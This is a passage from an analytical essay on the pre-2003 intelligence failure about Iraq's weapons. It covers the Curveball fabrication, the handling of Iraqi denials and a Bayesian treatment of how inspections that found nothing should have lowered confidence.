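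Other missing items could hardly have mattered by 2002. Iraq's sarin fell below the purity Iraq required for weapons within three to twelve months, and any botulinum toxin left from before 1991 would have lost most or all of its strength. The number of missing weapons was therefore a poor guide to how many Iraq could use.

Analysts could also read too much into ambiguous laboratory results. Iraq said it had never used the nerve agent VX in weapons except in a few tests. In 1998 American tests on fragments of missile warheads found traces of degraded VX, which left American analysts certain that Iraq was lying. When UNSCOM had more samples analysed, two laboratories found no trace of nerve agent. A third found a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent or, according to some experts, from a detergent.

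Blix tried to correct the most basic misunderstanding. On 6 February 2003, the day after Powell's presentation, he reminded the British Prime Minister, Tony Blair, that UNSCOM had described material as unaccounted for, not as present in Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation led by John Chilcot, recorded the exchange.

### From "no firm evidence" to certainty

The American agencies were much less certain in the late 1990s than in 2002. The table draws on the Robb-Silberman commission's account of their assessments.

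| Period | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | "No firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted its programme | Iraq was hiding parts of its programme but would probably wait for sanctions to end or inspections to shrink before making more agent | Iraq could start limited production within weeks if sanctions and inspections ended; no confirmation that it was producing |
| 1999–2000 | Still no firm evidence; more opportunity for secret research | Iraq was "probably continuing work"; by December 2000 a single source had reported production, which the agencies could not confirm | Iraq might have 10 to 100 tonnes of agent |
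| 2001 to mid-2002 | The CIA thought that aluminium tubes showed a renewed enrichment programme; other experts disagreed | CIA analysts judged that Iraq was making at least three agents | No evidence of large-scale production; still 10 to 100 tonnes |
| October 2002 | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | Iraq had biological weapons | Iraq had chemical weapons, was making more and probably had at least 100 tonnes |

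Even the earlier assessments did not rule out the worst case. In October 1997 the agencies' nuclear committee estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb. The committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but six years had passed since the war, so it could not say whether that period was already over or still to come. In 1999 the agencies told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes since the inspectors left, but that its past behaviour made such work likely.

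Three pieces of intelligence then changed their minds. In 2000 they began receiving Curveball's reports of mobile biological weapons plants. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy the aluminium tubes. From March 2002 satellite images showed lorries moving between ammunition depots, and analysts took some of the loads for chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of shipments that Iraq must be making more.

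These judgements were not independent. Some of the chemical analysts had doubted that Iraq had a significant stockpile, but the reports of mobile biological plants helped persuade them. If Iraq was hiding one kind of programme, it seemed more likely to be hiding another. An unreliable source on biological weapons could therefore make analysts more confident that Iraq had a chemical programme, even though he had said nothing about one.

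The agencies' estimates of Iraq's chemical agent started from discrepancies in Iraq's accounts. In 1999 they estimated that it had 10 to 100 tonnes and "could" make another 200 tonnes from precursors that were also unaccounted for. In October 2002 they raised their minimum estimate to 100 tonnes, which had been the maximum in 1999. A month earlier the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, had written that there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons.

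The Carnegie Endowment saw no sign in the public record of new, concrete evidence that could justify the shift. The Robb-Silberman commission, which had access to the classified files, found that the intelligence agencies had new evidence but should have seen how weak it was.

Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991, and fear of repeating that mistake made them readier to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint estimates, later said that in 2002 analysts had feared another "surprise similar to the one in 1991". The same concern affected their assessments of the biological programme, which they had also underestimated. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, saw a similar habit in Israel's intelligence services, which had failed to foresee the 1973 war. He argued that analysts there had learned that a gloomy forecast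 was safer for them, since nobody would punish them if the danger turned out not to exist.

### Did 1991 teach the right lesson?

By 2002 some people took Iraq's history as proof that inspections did not work, a view that Baute (2004) rejects in *Timeline Iraq*. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and so was defending his own agency, but the history mostly supports him. Inspectors missed the nuclear programme before 1991 when they visited only the places that Iraq declared. They had almost no chance of detecting work in buildings they never entered, so their negative findings were very weak evidence that Iraq had no hidden programme.

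Once inspectors could go where they liked, they forced Iraq to admit to its enrichment programme in less than two months, even though Iraq was moving the equipment around to hide it. They needed help from reconnaissance photographs and a defector. By October 1997, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the IAEA had reported no indication that Iraq still had the physical means to make useful amounts of bomb material.

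The American agencies had misjudged Iraq in 1990 while watching it from a distance, and they were doing so again between 1998 and 2002. The experience of 1991 was a good reason to distrust their estimates, which could be too high or too low, but they mostly worried about underestimating Iraq's weapons.

Sceptics of inspections had a stronger case with the biological programme, which Iraq hid from UNSCOM for four years despite UNSCOM's wide powers to search. Inspectors got Iraq to admit to the programme a month before Kamel fled, but they learned much more after he left. Biological work is also easier to hide than nuclear work, so there was more reason to doubt Blix's searches for biological weapons than ElBaradei's for a nuclear programme. Yet the 1991 surprise made American analysts especially nervous about the nuclear programme, where inspectors were more likely to find any hidden work.

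The four years without inspections were a reasonable cause for concern because, as Baute acknowledges, Iraq had made great progress on its nuclear programme in the four years from 1987 to 1990. But by the end of 1998 it had far less to work with and was under sanctions. Baute also admits that the IAEA had done little to publicise its success in the 1990s. By 2002 many of the officials who had followed the work had moved to other jobs, and their successors were more likely to have seen the alarming claims on television than to have read the agency's dry reports.

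*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic study of American policy, gives a more political explanation. It argues that the Pentagon needed new enemies to justify its budget after the Cold War, and that Iraq became the model for the wars it planned to fight. From the mid-1990s, the US government also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein. According to the study, American intelligence therefore focused on the few remaining unknowns about Iraq's nuclear programme and never considered that inspectors had succeeded in dismantling it. This may explain some of the pressure in Washington, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons.

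The Robb-Silberman commission called the analysts' starting hypothesis, that Iraq had hidden weapons, "not unreasonable". Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for his stocks, and only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up the weapons. But the commission thought the hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", which made analysts too ready to accept bad evidence. The Iraq Inquiry likewise thought that Iraq's past lies helped explain why Britain dismissed Iraq's denials. But it found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor British policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq might have no banned weapons or programmes.

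## What did defectors and other human sources add?

Most of the American evidence that Iraq was making biological weapons came from Curveball, who had invented it. Other Iraqis, including senior officials, reportedly told inspectors or Western intelligence officers that the weapons no longer existed. Their denials influenced the agencies' judgements far less than Curveball's story did.

### Curveball's story

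Curveball, a chemical engineer in his late twenties, flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* (2005), he first told German immigration officials that he had embezzled state money and would face prison at home. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg he changed his story, telling the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team that fitted out lorries to brew biological agents. He named six sites and said that in 1997 he had helped assemble one of the mobile plants at Djerf al Nadaf, a cluster of warehouses ten miles southeast of Baghdad.

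The BND questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001 but would not let American officers do the same, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English. Its officers usually interviewed him in Arabic through a translator and wrote their summaries in German. A team from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in Munich translated these into English and summarised them again. The DIA then sent almost 100 reports to the other American agencies.

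Nobody at the DIA tried to find out whether he was telling the truth. Its officers later told the Robb-Silberman commission, whose *Case Study* gives the fullest official account of the affair, that they had been only a "conduit" and that judging the information was the analysts' job. The CIA's analysts couldn't question him either, so they asked whether his lorries would work and whether his story fitted what they already knew. His account passed both tests. UNSCOM had long suspected that Iraq was making germs in vehicles, and in 1994 its inspectors stopped lorries in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream" and found that they were carrying ice cream. Passing these tests did not show that he was telling the truth, because an engineer could have described a workable mobile plant without ever having seen one.

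Curveball's claims also seem to have become stronger by the time they reached Washington. His German handlers told the Los Angeles Times that he had never claimed to have made biological agents or seen anyone else make them. He could not name the microbe, and he had first-hand knowledge of only one site, Djerf al Nadaf. But in February 2003 Bush cited "first-hand witnesses" to at least seven mobile factories. Powell told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians, whereas the Germans insisted that Curveball had only heard rumours of one. However, by 2005 the Germans had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and the Robb-Silberman commission records that Curveball did claim to have been at the accident.

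### The warnings

The first doubts came in May 2000, when the Germans let an American doctor test Curveball's blood for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English, contrary to what the BND had told the Americans, and that he seemed to have a bad hangover. Early in 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it couldn't find him.

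The most concrete warning also came in 2001, when two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al Nadaf showed a wall across the route that Curveball's lorries supposedly took in and out of the building. According to the Los Angeles Times, the images dated from 1997, the year he claimed to have been working there.

CIA analysts discounted the wall because they found the rest of his account plausible. They also speculated that it was a temporary structure that the Iraqis had put up to deceive American satellites. The agencies called such efforts "denial and deception", and Iraq had a long record of them. A fake wall was possible, but the analysts had no evidence of one, and they could have explained away any wrong description of the site in the same way. When satellites could not find a mobile plant that another source had described near Baghdad, the analysts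 again assumed that Iraq was hiding it.

In April 2002 a foreign intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's MI6, told the CIA it was not convinced Curveball was "wholly reliable". Some of his behaviour struck the service as typical of people who make things up. It was still inclined to believe much of what he had reported, and it continued to support his information officially.

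That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, asked a BND officer over lunch in Washington for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the officer replied that Curveball had had a breakdown and was probably a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this if anyone asked officially. Drumheller said he passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

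Human sources added very little. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 attributed its claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the plants and each of the other sources only one. The estimate also called him "credible". According to the Robb-Silberman commission, the analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, though most readers would have taken the word to mean that the agencies trusted him.

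### The dispute of December 2002

In December, senior CIA officials learned that the president or another leading figure would soon give a speech on Iraq's weapons. On the 19th, an assistant to John McLaughlin, the agency's deputy director, called a meeting to settle how much the CIA trusted Curveball.

The officer responsible for dealings with Germany argued against using Curveball. She pointed out that nobody had checked his background, and that his information had improved suspiciously over time, then dwindled once he had permission to stay in Germany. She also argued that the evidence that seemed to confirm his story showed only that he had been to certain places, and that he could have taken other details from published material. The CIA's main analyst on Iraq's biological weapons replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them.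 According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst added that she had confirmed many of the details on the internet, and the other officer answered that Curveball had got them there too.

McLaughlin's assistant sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the expert on the case, although he knew that without Curveball the agency would have one other human source on the mobile plants and "not much more". The next day he drafted a memorandum stating that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after an "exhaustive review". Further down, he noted that the Germans might be losing confidence in Curveball. On 20 December the BND again refused to let the Americans meet Curveball, but allowed them to use his information publicly as long as they protected his identity.

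The officer responsible for Germany said she also took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, who told her that analysts should make such judgements. Pavitt did not remember the meeting, but told the commission that he would have agreed with that view. Like the DIA, he left the decision to analysts, who could judge whether the story was plausible but could not investigate the man who told it.

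On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify the reports and that the source was "problematical". Drumheller said he crossed the material out of a draft of Powell's speech and raised the problem with McLaughlin. He said he also raised it with George Tenet, the CIA's director, the night before Powell spoke. McLaughlin and Tenet denied this. The Robb-Silberman commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about them.

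Just before the speech, the doctor who had met Curveball put his own concerns in writing. His supervisor answered that "this war is going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The supervisor later told Senate investigators that he was only giving his opinion that war looked inevitable.

Several people trusted the case because they thought someone else had better evidence. Drumheller assumed that other sources existed. American colleagues kept assuring the Germans that three or four sources had confirmed the story, and the Germans expected Powell to produce evidence from satellites or special forces. On 5 February they saw him present their own informant's account, illustrated with CIA drawings of the lorries.

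### The search of Djerf al Nadaf

UN inspectors searched the site on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. The warehouse doors were locked, so Rocco Casagrande, an American microbiologist, climbed on a UN vehicle, pulled open a metal flap in the wall and crawled in over a heap of corn. He took two samples from cracks in the floor, two from holes in the wall and one from a discarded shower basin outside. That afternoon he tested them for the DNA of dangerous bacteria and viruses and found none. The search lasted three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times.

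The five samples were fairly weak evidence against Curveball, because the alleged accident was more than four years earlier and the Iraqis could have cleaned the building since then. The building itself was much stronger evidence. He had said that lorries could enter from either end, but inspectors found no garage doors there, and a solid wall six feet high surrounded most of the warehouse. Satellite images had shown the wall in the same place in 1997, so a temporary wall built to deceive satellites would have had to stay up for about six years.

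Another biological team inspected the seed company at Djerf al Nadaf on 28 February, according to a press statement published by the IAEA. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of mobile biological plants.

### The withdrawal

After the invasion, American investigators found Curveball's personnel file in a government storeroom in Baghdad. He had been a junior trainee engineer, and his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun. Travel records obtained in January 2004 confirmed that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. By the end of October 2003 the CIA analysts investigating him in Iraq had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that his reporting was "all false". But the agency's managers would not withdraw it yet, partly because they still hoped to question him and partly because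 they worried about how an admission would look.

The BND finally let a CIA officer interview Curveball in March 2004. The officer showed him satellite images of the wall, which he could not or would not explain. In May the CIA and the DIA recalled all his reports, more than four years after the first and 14 months after the invasion. The CIA thought he had lied to get asylum. He did not confess at the time, but he later admitted the fabrication publicly under his real name, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi (The World, *Informant who lied about WMDs goes public*, 2013).

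### The three sources who seemed to confirm it

When the agencies wrote the National Intelligence Estimate, they thought that three other people had backed up Curveball's account of mobile plants.

Another asylum seeker had told the DIA in June 2001 that Iraq had mobile plants. In October 2003 he contradicted this. CIA analysts asked the DIA to find out why, but the DIA gave them no further information. By the time the Robb-Silberman commission reported, the DIA had neither recalled nor corrected his original report.

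The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, brought the DIA a former major in Iraqi intelligence. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged that he was making things up, and in May the DIA issued a notice saying so. But the DIA neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise his information. By July they were using it again. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech, nine months after the notice. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings where Powell's team checked the speech, but did not realise that the information came from this man.

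The last source gave a single report of fermentation equipment mounted on lorries and railway cars. The Robb-Silberman commission called him problematic but kept its reasons classified. The Los Angeles Times described all three sources as frauds.

The CIA found no evidence that the exile group, which is sometimes blamed for the whole story, had coached Curveball. CIA investigators also concluded that sources connected to the group had a "negligible" effect on the agencies' overall assessments.

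### How biological claims strengthened the chemical case

Curveball's reports about biological weapons (BW) also helped persuade sceptical analysts that Iraq had chemical weapons (CW). One CIA analyst told the commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence".

The October estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had both biological and chemical weapons. Both conclusions depended to some degree on a man whom no American had been allowed to question. Inferring one hidden programme from another was reasonable as long as the mobile plants were real, but a reader could easily have taken the two conclusions as separate and supporting each other.

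Analysts needed human sources because their own evidence about chemical weapons was poor. They relied mainly on satellite images of lorries at ammunition depots. The traffic seemed to increase in March 2002, but the United States had begun taking many more pictures of suspect sites at the same time, so analysts might have counted more lorries even if the number of trips had not changed.

Their human sources on chemical weapons were no better:

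- An Iraqi chemist claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts knew that this was absurd, but they still accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to keep the nerve agent VX stable.
- Another source reported a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin. Castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin. Analysts knew this too, and decided that the factory could make both.
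- A third reported on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes alike, although Iraq kept such programmes strictly separate. Analysts didn't notice, because each of them saw only the reports on their own subject.

In the first two cases, the analysts corrected or threw out the parts they could not believe and kept the rest. They should have treated the mistakes as a reason to distrust the source.

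### Iraqis who said the weapons were gone

The best-documented denial came from Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in 1995. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that he met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, and one other official each from UNSCOM and the IAEA in Amman on the evening of 22 August. They talked for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court.

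Kamel told them, "I ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons." He said that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and missiles, but still had blueprints and moulds for making missiles. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003), an opinion article, quotes these passages from the transcript. Kamel also said that Iraq had put VX into bombs in the last days of its war with Iran, but had never used them and had ended the programme.

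Bush cited Kamel in his speech of 7 October 2002, as Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi defector says Iraq destroyed* recounts. Bush and Powell used the defection to show how much Iraq had concealed, but did not mention that Kamel had also said the weapons were gone. Newsweek later obtained the transcript and reported Kamel's statement.

It is much less clear what Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, told the CIA. In September 2002 the agency received information through an intermediary from a senior Iraqi official, whom NBC News identified in 2006 as Sabri. Dawn's *Ex-Iraqi FM was on CIA payroll* (2006) relays NBC's report that he was paid $100,000. The accounts of his message conflict:

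| Account | What the official reportedly said |
|---|---|
| CIA documents from 2002, as three Republican senators described them in 2006 | Iraq was making and stockpiling chemical weapons and working secretly on a nuclear one. Its biological work was too limited to count as a real weapons programme. |
| NBC News, 2006 | Iraq had chemical weapons but no active biological or nuclear programme. |
| Tyler Drumheller, 2006 | Iraq had no active programme for weapons of mass destruction. |
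| Bill Murray, the CIA's former chief in Paris, 2013 | Saddam Hussein had given some old chemical weapons to loyal tribes and intended to have more, but otherwise had "virtually nothing". |

In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq’s WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006), the senators wrote that no document on the case indicated that the source had denied the weapons programmes, although the committee was still looking into it. NBC's version comes from Democracy Now!'s *Ex-Iraq FM Acted as Paid CIA Informant* (2006), Drumheller's from The Nation's *One More Insider Denounces Bush*, and Murray's from the International Business Times' *Did Two Liars Start the War of the 21st Century?* Sabri himself called the story "totally fabricated", according to *MI6 and CIA were told before invasion* (2013).

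Sabri is a poor example of a truthful witness whom the CIA ignored, because documents written at the time are better evidence than memories years later. The Robb-Silberman commission describes what seems to be the same report, without naming the official. It adds that when CIA officers interviewed him after the invasion, he denied having said that Iraq was making chemical weapons. The intermediary may have embellished the official's message, or the official may have denied it to protect himself.

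Even by the CIA's account, part of what the official said contradicted the agencies. He had described Iraq's biological work as amateurish just as the agencies were about to declare, relying on Curveball, that it was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. Tenet later said that this and other information had "solidified and reinforced" the agencies' judgements. A few senior policymakers and the estimate's main author saw the report, but most analysts did not. The official had also denied that Iraq had any contact with al-Qaeda. The CIA did not circulate that denial, and told the Senate committee that this was because it contained nothing new.

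Tahir Habbush, the head of Iraqi intelligence, gave a clearer denial, telling a senior MI6 officer in Jordan in January 2003 that Iraq had no active weapons programmes. According to *Spies Managed to Fool the World* (2013), people thought he wanted to negotiate a deal to prevent the invasion. Robin Butler, who led a British inquiry into the intelligence, learned of the meeting only after publishing his report. The Independent's *West 'ignored evidence from senior Iraqis' that WMDs did not exist* reports that Butler told the BBC MI6 had discounted the message as "something designed by Saddam to mislead".

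The CIA also tried to reach Iraqi scientists through their families. The journalist James Risen wrote in *State of War* (2006) that about 30 relatives agreed to ask the scientists about the weapons, and that all of them reported back that the programmes had ended. By his account, the agency did not pass this on to policymakers. Scientists had less reason to lie to relatives than to foreign spies, so these denials could have been the most informative of all, but Risen relied partly on unnamed officials.

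### Was it fair to treat the denials differently?

MI6 had good reason to be wary when Habbush denied that Iraq had weapons. He served Saddam Hussein and wanted to stop a war, and a loyal official would have denied that Iraq had weapons whether or not it did. His denial was therefore weak evidence that Iraq had none, but his motives did not make it more likely that Iraq had them.

Exiles had reasons to lie as well. Germany offered Iraqi refugees generous benefits, and exiles with secrets could expect special attention. A former DIA official who helped question about 50 exiles in Germany told the Los Angeles Times that most of what they said was "garbage". Curveball largely stopped cooperating after Germany granted him asylum. If Habbush's motives were enough to discount his denial, the agencies should have been just as suspicious of Curveball's accusations.

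Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA who reviewed its prewar intelligence, defended the analysts in the Los Angeles Times (2004). He argued that when analysts can't go back to a source, they have to ask whether the story is logical and whether the person could have been in the right place at the right time. He said Curveball had met those tests. But people who already believe that Iraq has hidden weapons will find an accusation more logical than a denial, even if it is false. No one had established that Curveball was in the right place, either. He had no job at the engineering centre after 1995, and he was out of the country for part of the time he described.

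Kamel deserved more attention than a loyal official because he had broken with the regime and told inspectors things that damaged it. He had admitted that Iraq put VX into weapons, and Iraq was still denying this in 1998, except for a few tests. There was good reason for caution, since he had run the programmes during years of concealment and was dead by 2002, so nobody could question him again. He also could not know what Iraq did after August 1995, so his statement could not rule out new production. But it was direct evidence about the unaccounted-for weapons from before 1991. In February 2003, inspectors watched the Iraqis dig up bomb fragments that supported at least part of what he had said.

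The agencies could also have tested both the accusations and the denials by checking details where possible. Curveball had given them details of a building, a route and an employer. Satellite images contradicted his account of the route a year before the October estimate, but the analysts still believed him. They accepted accusations that were merely plausible but required proof before believing a denial.

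## How much should finding nothing have changed a reasonable mind?

The searches that found nothing should have made everyone less sure that Iraq had banned weapons, but how much less depended on the weapon. They were strong evidence against a revived nuclear programme but almost none against a few hidden shells. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons could reasonably still have thought it likely in March 2003. But to remain 90 per cent sure, they would have had to believe that the inspectors had no chance of finding such weapons even if they existed.

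### Rumsfeld's slogan

On 6 June 2002 a reporter at NATO headquarters asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, why he thought the real situation with terrorism and weapons of mass destruction was worse than the facts showed. Rumsfeld answered that he had gone back over old intelligence and found that governments had sometimes taken years, in some cases as many as 13, to learn of an important event (US Department of Defense, *Defense Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference, June 6*, 2002). In the same answer he said that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", a phrase already more than a century old that people often use to dismiss a failed search.

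When Donald Rumsfeld said in June 2002 that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, he was talking about intelligence in general. Christopher Stephens's *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011) treats the slogan as a comment on the UN inspectors' failure to find weapons in Iraq, but the inspectors did not return there until almost six months after Rumsfeld spoke. The slogan was fair enough at the time, because nobody had inspected Iraq since 1998. As Stephens points out, someone who never looks for bear tracks around a cabin won't see any, whether or not a bear has come by. The slogan no longer fitted by March 2003, because inspectors had by then looked in several hundred places.

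Stephens shows that a failed search counts against a claim as long as the searcher was not completely certain beforehand and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the claim was true. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, argues for the same conclusion. A person's confidence before a search is a weighted average of the confidence they would have after finding something and the confidence they would have after finding nothing, so it must lie between the two. If a drum of anthrax would have made someone surer that Iraq was guilty, an empty warehouse had to make them less sure. Otherwise they could expect to become surer just by ordering a search.

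### Working out the size of the drop

Imagine 1,000 countries for which the evidence looks exactly as it did for Iraq, 900 of which have hidden weapons. Inspectors search them all, with a 50 per cent chance of finding weapons in each country that has them, and find weapons in 450. The other 450 armed countries pass, and so do the 100 that have nothing to hide. Of these 550 countries with a clean result, 450, or 82 per cent, have weapons.

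The same reasoning works for any numbers. Call the prior *p* and the detection probability *d*, and assume for now that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Then:

**probability of weapons after a clean search = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)**

The numerator is the chance that weapons exist and the inspectors miss them. The denominator adds the chance that there are no weapons to find. The formula is a special case of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. If *p* is 0.9, a clean search lowers the probability that weapons exist to 0.82 when *d* is 0.5, 0.64 when *d* is 0.8, and 0.31 when *d* is 0.95.

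| Confidence before the search | After, if *d* = 20% | After, if *d* = 50% | After, if *d* = 80% | After, if *d* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 65% | 54% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% |

These figures are illustrations, as are all the others that follow. Nobody measured how likely the inspectors were to find weapons in Iraq.

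A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that weapons exist by 1 − *d*, where *d* is the chance that the search would have found them if they existed. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that weapons exist puts the odds at nine to one. If *d* is 80 per cent, a clean search lowers those odds to 1.8 to one. To bring them below even, *d* would have to be at least 89 per cent. For someone who starts out 99 per cent sure, it would have to be about 99 per cent.

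A person who starts out 100 per cent certain will stay certain however good the search is. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American officials often spoke of "absolute certainty" about Iraq. At the same press conference where he used the slogan, Rumsfeld said that Iraq had a biological weapons programme "without question". If they meant such phrases literally, no inspection could have changed their minds. They may only have meant that they were very sure, but even someone who is 99 per cent sure has to accept that some possible search would change their mind.

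### What if Iraq could hide anything?

Stephens adds that people must take account of everything else they know, a condition that sceptics of inspections could have used in their defence. Suppose a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. The snow will then be smooth whether or not a bear has visited, so smooth snow is no longer evidence either way. Iraq had certainly concealed evidence in the past. Someone who believed that it could hide its weapons from any inspector would set *d* at zero, and the formula would leave their confidence unchanged.

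A clean search gives such a person no reason to become either less or more confident that Iraq had weapons. It would count in favour of hidden weapons only if inspectors were more likely to report weapons in a country that had none than in a country that had some, which means *d* would have to be smaller than the false-alarm rate.

A clean search could, in principle, make it more likely that a country is armed. A guilty government might clear out its depots while an innocent one left old junk lying around, and inspectors did find 18 empty chemical warheads in Iraq. If any relic counted as a find, a disarmed but careless country could easily set off a false alarm. But the effect would be small. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance of a find in an armed country and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a disarmed one, a clean search would raise a 90 per cent belief that the country was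 armed to only 90.5 per cent. False alarms should be much rarer than that for finds of actual anthrax or nerve agent, because laboratories can test a sample more than once.

Perfect concealment was also only a possibility, and a reasonable person would have given it a probability. In *The Iraq WMD Intelligence Failure* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis criticises the American and British agencies for treating deception "as a given rather than as a hypothesis to be tested". Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that Iraq can hide its weapons perfectly, and that if it can't, a round of inspections has an 80 per cent chance of finding them. The overall chance of detection, *d*, is then 40 per cent, and a round that finds nothing should lower a 90 per cent belief that Iraq has weapons to 84 per cent.

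More rounds of the same kind would hardly help. After ten clean rounds this person should still be 82 per cent sure, because weapons that Iraq could hide perfectly the first time would also survive the other nine. If each round had had a separate 40 per cent chance of success, ten clean rounds would have cut the belief to 5 per cent. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this problem in archaeology, criminal evidence and cryptographers' tests for prime numbers. They found that even a small chance of a systemic failure, one that affects all the results together, makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the prime-number tests had underestimated the risk of a wrong result by a factor of up to 2^80.

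UNMOVIC's 731 inspections were much weaker evidence than 731 independent tests would have been. If Iraq was keeping its weapons on lorries, visits to buildings could all have missed them for the same reason. To shake a belief in perfect concealment, inspectors needed methods that would not all fail together. The IAEA came closer to this by combining water samples, radiation surveys, purchasing records and seals, because Iraq would have had trouble defeating all of them with one trick.

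### Four claims about Iraq

"Weapons of mass destruction" covered everything from a uranium plant to a few forgotten shells, so no single detection probability, *d*, could apply to them all. The table below gives each claim an invented *d* and shows how a search that finds nothing would change the confidence of two people, one who starts out 90 per cent sure the claim is true and one who starts out 70 per cent sure.

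| Claim | Invented *d* | Starting at 90% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A revived nuclear programme | 95% | 31% | 10% |
| Hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent | 60% | 78% | 48% |
| Mobile biological laboratories | 30% | 86% | 62% |
| A few old chemical shells | 2% | 90% | 70% |

A nuclear programme gets the highest figure because it was the easiest of the four to detect. The American agencies had only moderate confidence in much of the nuclear case, so 70 per cent is probably the fairer starting point. The IAEA's conclusions about the Niger documents and the aluminium tubes removed some of the reasons for starting as high as 70. If those conclusions lowered someone's estimate to 40 per cent, the clean search would lower it further, to about 3 per cent.

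Hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent would have taken up a lot of space, but the inspectors had to look in the right places. Officials who claimed to know where the weapons were should have expected searches to find them. The Carnegie Endowment reports that members of the US administration "repeatedly cited very specific locations". If the intelligence about a location was good, inspectors who went there were very likely to find something, so finding nothing was strong evidence that the intelligence was bad.

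But inspectors couldn't visit every such place. Jervis notes that they had time to follow up only half the leads Britain gave them, and that the United States may not have passed on everything it had. Suppose any weapons were certain to be at one of the British sites, each site was equally likely, and no visit could miss them. The inspectors would still have had only a 50 per cent chance of finding them, so finding nothing would lower a 90 per cent belief that the weapons existed to 82 per cent.

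Mobile laboratories could have been driven away, and the inspectors never set up the random road checks that might have caught them. A few old shells could have been in any shed in the country. Ruling them out would have taken an impractically thorough search, and the Iraqi government itself might not have known whether any remained.

### How belief retreats

When a search fails, people who believed in the weapons can move to a version of the claim that the search did not test. Some of this is perfectly rational. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has, or recently had, banned weapons, and divides that belief among three versions:

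| Possibility | Before the search | Chance that the search finds it | After a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stocks in places that inspectors can reach | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| A small, well-hidden stock | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Weapons that Iraq has just destroyed or sent abroad | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| No weapons | 10% | – | 20% |

The clean search rightly makes this person think a small, well-hidden stock is more likely than before. But their belief in weapons of any kind has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, and their belief in large stocks has fallen sharply. A CIA memorandum quoted in *The Iraq WMD Intelligence Failure* argued that years of fruitless searches for biological production units "indicate they are well hidden". That was correct if the units existed, but the failed searches also made it less likely that they did.

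By May 2003 the White House had publicly conceded that Iraq might have destroyed its weapons before the war, according to MERIP's *Dual Use Material and the Weapons Search in Iraq* (2003). That July the economist Charles Wolf, in *Absent Weapons Don't Imply Faulty Intelligence* (2003), listed three ways the weapons could have existed and still be missing. Iraq might have destroyed them or moved them to another country, or the chemical and biological agents might have decomposed into something harmless.

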